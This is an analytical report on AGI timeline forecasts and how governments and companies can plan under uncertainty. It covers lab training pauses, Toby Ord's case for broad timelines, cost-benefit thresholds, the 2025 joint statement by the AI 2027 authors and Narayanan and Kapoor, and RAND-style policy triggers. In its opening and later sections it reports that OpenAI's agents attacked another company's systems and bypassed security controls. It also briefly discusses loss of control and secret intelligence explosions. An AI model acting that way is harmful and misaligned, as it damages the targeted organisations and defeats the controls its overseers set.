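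OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused some work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of its training in August and a longer hold on its largest planned run. In September, the Associated Press reported that the company had paused training of its latest models, and Reuters reported that it had shelved the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

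OpenAI acted mainly in response to what its models had done, rather than to forecasts. Its agents had attacked another company's systems and bypassed security controls. Predictions of superintelligence may have made these incidents look like the start of something worse, and so made a pause easier to justify. The effect on AGI's arrival is probably small so far. A two-week pause at one company delays the field by at most two weeks, and by less if its rivals keep working. METR's November estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate shows no sign of a slowdown, although it may partly reflect earlier work.

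Overly optimistic forecasts can also delay AGI. When the promises of the 1960s failed, the British government withdrew most of its support for AI research. If today's investors expected AGI by 2028 and lost patience in 2029, companies might have to cancel data centres they would have needed in 2032.

### What a date means when people react to it

Some forecasters, including the AI Futures Project and Paul Christiano, now give dates that assume no substantial slowdown. To predict what will happen, a forecaster also has to account for the chance of a slowdown.

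Suppose she gives AGI a 60% chance by the end of 2028 without a slowdown and 20% with one, and thinks a slowdown is 30% likely. Her overall forecast is

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%

So she can truthfully say both that AGI will probably arrive by then if nobody slows down and that it probably won't arrive by then. She should also say in advance what would count as a slowdown, such as the leading companies halting their largest training runs for six months. Otherwise she could blame a missed date on any short pause, and her critics could call a warning that worked a false alarm.

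Reactions to forecasts can make news about AI matter more or less than it would by itself. Suppose a technical advance would bring AGI 12 months closer if nobody reacted to it. For every month by which the expected date moves earlier, people's reactions move it by a further k months, which is positive if they invest more and negative if they slow AI down. If forecasters foresee these reactions, the total shift is

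shift = 12 + k × shift, so shift = 12 / (1 − k)

| Reaction to each month's change | k | Total shift towards an earlier date |
|---|---|---|
| Strong rush of investment | 0.5 | 24 months |
| Modest rise in investment | 0.2 | 15 months |
| None | 0 | 12 months |
| Moderate slowdown | −0.5 | 8 months |
| Strong slowdown | −1 | 6 months |

Nobody has measured k, and it could change sign. In 2025 the visible reaction to early forecasts was mostly more investment, while in 2026 there were also pauses and calls for restraint. Two forecasters who agree about the technology can therefore give different dates because one expects a stronger response from investors and the other expects governments to step in.

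## What can be decided while the date is unsettled?

Governments, charities and companies have to plan for AI before anyone knows when AGI will arrive. The date matters a great deal for some of their plans and hardly at all for others.

### Broad timelines

In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that most people should spread their probabilities over a wide range of years rather than choose between early and late dates.

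He starts from the fact that well-informed people still disagree after years of argument. Someone who is sure transformation will come between 2027 and 2030 has to believe experts who expect it in the 2040s have almost no chance of being right. But when two equally informed people disagree, each should expect the other to be right about half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and nobody knows all of them well enough to judge every argument.

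Ord adds that the experts are unsure themselves. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to become at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% range runs from three to 100 years away.

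Kokotajlo has become more confident since then. The forecast Ord used gave its milestone a 28% chance of arriving before the current presidential term ends in January 2029, while in November 2026 Kokotajlo gave a similar milestone a more than 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Experts still disagree, though, as Erdil still gives about 20%. Ord's argument assumes that the experts are about equally reliable, which is a reasonable default when nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI.

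Planners most need the probability that transformation will come soon, and a wide range of dates leaves that open. Two forecasters could both say "three to 100 years" while one gives a 15% chance of transformation within five years and the other gives 35%. A forecaster with such a range is also hard to prove wrong, so she may never have to defend her view. And if ten people with different evidence all publish something close to the group's average, a minister can't tell which of them has found a good reason to expect an early date. Forecasters can avoid most of these problems by publishing their probabilities for each year and explaining them. Ord does give a figure for the next five years, about one in five.

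Ord also expects ministers to misuse the idea. A minister who hears that transformation could come next year or in 25 years may plan for whichever date suits her. He compares her to a mayor who learns that the volcano next to his town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and who carries on as if it won't because experts consider that credible too. Ord thinks she can't wait for the experts to agree either, because the uncertainty will probably last until the changes are under way, when only the crudest measures will still be available.

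### Planning for several dates

In the forecast Ord used, Kokotajlo gave AI a 28% chance of reaching the milestone in the current presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. A government that prepared only for the most likely term would ignore 65% of the probability. Ord wants governments, universities and civil society to do more about the early dates, when they would be least prepared. Zvi tells his readers to prepare both for upheaval in 2027 and for a 2029 that looks mostly normal.

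Ord worries that people who already work on AI safety may be making the opposite mistake, neglecting projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field, training students or writing a book. He reckons that a book needs about five years to have much effect. If there is a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives first, the book keeps 80% of its expected value, so it is still the better choice if it would do more than 1.25 times as much good as the best quick project when AI doesn't arrive first. If the chance is 50%, the book would have to do more than twice as much good. Ord adds that fewer people work on AI safety now than will later, which is another reason to favour quick projects.

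Plans for later dates also shouldn't rely on today's politics. By 2035 the United States will have had at least two more presidential elections, the leading AI companies may have gone bankrupt, and unemployment may have made voters much angrier about AI. Ord would therefore put less effort into pleasing whoever currently runs governments and AI companies.

### When forecasters should make the same choice

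Suppose a measure costs C and would prevent a loss of V if transformation comes soon. If p is the chance of that, the measure is worth taking when

p × V > C

or, put another way, when V / C is greater than 1 / p. Someone who puts p at 50% should act if the loss is more than twice the cost. At 20% it has to be more than five times the cost, and at 1% more than 100 times.

If a government could spend $100 million on a laboratory to test AI models, neither the 50% forecaster nor the 20% forecaster would build it to prevent $150 million of damage, but both would build it to prevent $1 billion. They disagree only if it would prevent between $200 million and $500 million. A 50% forecaster and a 1% forecaster disagree over a wider range, from $200 million to $10 billion.

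Kokotajlo and Erdil are roughly the 50% and 20% forecasters. Their disagreement gets a lot of attention, but it should change fewer decisions than the disagreement between either of them and someone who considers a near transformation almost impossible. Their probabilities differ by a factor of 2.5, and nobody can estimate V, the size of the loss, that precisely, so they could easily disagree more about V than about the probability.

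### Measures that do harm if the forecast is wrong

Some measures have costs beyond the money spent on them. If H is the harm that a measure does when transformation doesn't come soon, it is worth taking when

p × V > C + (1 − p) × H

The table shows how large V has to be, as a multiple of C.

| Harm if the forecast is wrong | p = 50% | p = 20% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 5 | 100 |
| Equal to the cost | 3 | 9 | 199 |
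| Ten times the cost | 12 | 45 | 1,090 |

The 20% forecaster's threshold is 2.5 times the 50% forecaster's if a measure cannot backfire, and nearly four times if backfiring would do ten times as much harm as the measure costs. Forecasters should therefore argue most about dates when discussing measures that could backfire.

Ord suggests that American limits on chip exports could be an example. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, the limits may have given China 13 years and a strong incentive to build its own chip industry. The limits would look much better if it arrived in 2028.

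Narayanan and Kapoor's case against restricting access to powerful AI also rests on a harm of this kind, a loss of resilience. A hospital is easier to attack if it can't use a good model to search its own software for security flaws. This harm could occur even if transformation came soon. If the harm did occur then, the restriction would prevent less damage than its supporters expect.

People who favour restrictions can answer that waiting removes the choice, because nobody can recall a model that a million people have downloaded. A government can repeal a licensing rule, though the companies with licences may lobby to keep it.

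How soon to act depends on what a late start could still achieve. Suppose clear warning signs will appear only if transformation is coming, and a government that waits for them can still prevent a fraction f of the loss. If the measure does no harm and would still be worth its cost after the wait, starting now is better when

V / C > (1 − p) / (p × (1 − f))

For the forecaster who puts the probability at 20%, V has to be more than eight times C if a late start would prevent half the loss, and more than 40 times C if it would prevent nine tenths. A testing laboratory that takes years to staff is closer to the first case, while an emergency rule that a legislature can pass in a week is closer to the second, as long as the signs appear in time.

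### What the two camps agreed in 2025

In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, published a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor in Asterisk, titled *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It grew out of a two-day workshop that July, where the participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, brought the group together and wrote the first draft.

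In the statement, "strong AGI" means AI that learns, adapts, works independently and coordinates at least as well as top humans, and does virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply. This is a higher standard than most definitions of AGI set.

| What they agreed | What they still disputed |
|---|---|
| 1. AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI, and people will mostly move to other tasks as AI takes over theirs | The *AI 2027* authors think AI may stop being normal somewhat earlier |
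| 2. Strong AGI within ten years would not be a normal technology | Narayanan and Kapoor think building it requires slow feedback from the real world; the others think it will more likely than not come within ten years |
| 3. AI may match experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 | How far test scores carry over to jobs; Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain better at many jobs for at least 50 years |
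| 4. Strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029, and AI may still fail at chores such as booking a flight | Whether developers will fix such failures within about ten years or need much longer |
| 5. AI will matter at least as much as the internet | How much more it could matter |
| 6. Nobody has solved alignment, so people need other safeguards too | Whether other safeguards could control AI far more capable than people |
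| 7. Today's AI must not control critical systems or make important decisions alone | The *AI 2027* authors might allow it later, after rigorous proof of safety |
| 8. Developers should have to disclose their safety measures, with independent audits and protection for whistleblowers | None stated |
| 9. Governments need their own experts on AI | None stated |
| 10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good and can help defenders | None stated |
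| 11. A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, and governments should watch for one | Whether automated research would cause an explosion at all |

Some of the predictions already look out of date, but that is no reason to abandon the recommendations in points 6 to 11. When they signed, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen had median forecasts for strong AGI of 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively. Kokotajlo and Lifland have since moved their forecasts much earlier, so they would probably not sign point 4 again. All five authors also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science by itself in early 2029. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof will count against that if mathematicians confirm it.

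Most of those recommendations would do fairly little harm if AGI is far away, which helps explain why the authors could agree on them. They took no joint position on licences, open models, export controls or a pause, where a mistaken forecast would do more harm.

### Kokotajlo, Erdil and the case for a pause

Kokotajlo and Erdil also found common ground in November 2026, though Patel had expected a debate. They agreed that a serious plan is needed and that, if superintelligence will require a global treaty, the United States should stop antagonising China. They still disagreed about how AI systems would treat people if they vastly outnumbered and outthought us, and about how reassuring it is that today's AI mostly seems nice.

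Kokotajlo and Erdil also differ over how urgently AI companies need to slow down. Kokotajlo thinks people will probably lose control of AI within a couple of years unless the companies slow down substantially. Erdil thinks a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 is enough reason to want a plan, but that it is too early to pause.

Some campaigners for a pause consider the discussion of dates a distraction. They think the danger has been great enough to justify action for years, and that a plan that changes with every new forecast is too fragile to be worth much. They also complain that people give up promising projects that would peak in 2029 and spend months looking for quicker ones that turn out to be worse.

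The case for acting before the date is settled is strong for measures that do little harm, because raising the estimated chance that AGI is near from 20% to 50% often leaves the decision unchanged. The case is much weaker for a pause, which would delay useful products and medical research if the danger was still decades away. Someone who thinks a pause would prevent human extinction may still favour one at almost any probability. But many people in government don't yet believe that AI could be that dangerous within ten years, and a careful forecast may persuade them where a demand for a pause would not.

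### Policies that depend on the date

For their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on when transformative AI arrives. They recommend some investments whether it arrives in 2030 or 2050, or through methods quite unlike today's:

- technical experts in government;
- the ability to test advanced AI;
- systems for tracking its progress;
- forums where countries can coordinate.

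The overlap with the joint statement is large. These investments cost money, but on any timeline a government will have work for employees who understand AI.

Other policies make sense only under certain timelines. Strict near-term safety requirements assume that transformation is close, while a wait-and-see approach to jobs assumes it isn't. Sarma and colleagues want policymakers to state such assumptions openly and plan when to reconsider them.

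Sarma and colleagues also match each kind of policy to the evidence that should prompt it. Security measures should respond to the capabilities AI systems have shown, even before release, and should assume the earlier of the plausible dates. Support for research and computing should continue at a steady pace, because stopping and restarting wastes years of training and construction. Help for workers can begin when job losses appear, provided the government has already set up the programmes. They acknowledge that this last recommendation also depends on the date, because retraining may fail if AI replaces a large share of office workers very quickly.

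### Which triggers have been met?

Sarma and colleagues say planners should reconsider any plan that assumes a distant date if, for example, AI is found to complete multiweek software projects by itself or to have substantially automated more than half of AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a similar trigger in Anthropic's safety policy. The trigger requires overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automation to be a plausible cause.

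| Trigger | Evidence by November 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| AI completes multiweek software projects alone | AI finishes tasks of about one working week in tests | Not yet shown |
| AI substantially automates over half of AI research | Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August | Not on published figures |
| AI doubles the fastest earlier pace of progress | Anthropic is progressing at about twice its 2024–25 pace | Possibly |

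The first trigger may be close. If a time horizon of one working week doubles in 3.6 months, as The Information's figures suggest, AI will reach two weeks by early 2027. But in October, OpenAI's agents had a time horizon of only 2.2 hours at a 50% success rate on the company's own research tasks. At the growth rate fitted to OpenAI's figures, they would reach two working weeks (80 hours) at the end of 2028, or around 2040 at an 80% success rate. Planners need to decide in advance which success rate counts, and whether AI has to do the work in a test or in a real company. Naam notes that Anthropic hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's, so outsiders can't make the same comparison for Anthropic.

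On the second trigger, Anthropic's figure could pass 50% early in 2027 if it keeps rising at its recent pace. METR's 80% figure for the company is AI's share of the acceleration, not the share of research that AI has automated. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that staff told METR that research still advances mainly through people using AI, not through AI working alone. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees with access to the company's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered those answers very weak evidence.

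Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has already met its own policy's trigger, which is progress at twice the fastest earlier rate. Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the trigger. On the company's index of test results, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the pace may or may not have doubled. METR also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If an earlier period was faster, the present pace could be below the trigger. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

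Two of RAND's broader assessments from early 2026 are already out of date. Sarma and colleagues wrote that AI was well below expert level on FrontierMath and had limited ability to carry out complex operations on its own in sensitive fields such as cybersecurity. By September, AI was scoring above 90% on FrontierMath, and OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. Under Sarma and colleagues' rule, governments should already be responding to the break-in, whatever they believe about AGI.

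Sarma and colleagues warn against treating such findings as trip wires that set off a fixed response. AI has passed professional exams and mastered tests meant to stay hard for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People also argue about what a milestone means once AI has reached it. However, officials can easily ignore a trigger that commits them to nothing. A legislature could promise to hold a review within, say, 60 days of a trigger without deciding the outcome in advance. Yearly reviews alone would be too slow if transformation is near, since a time horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year.
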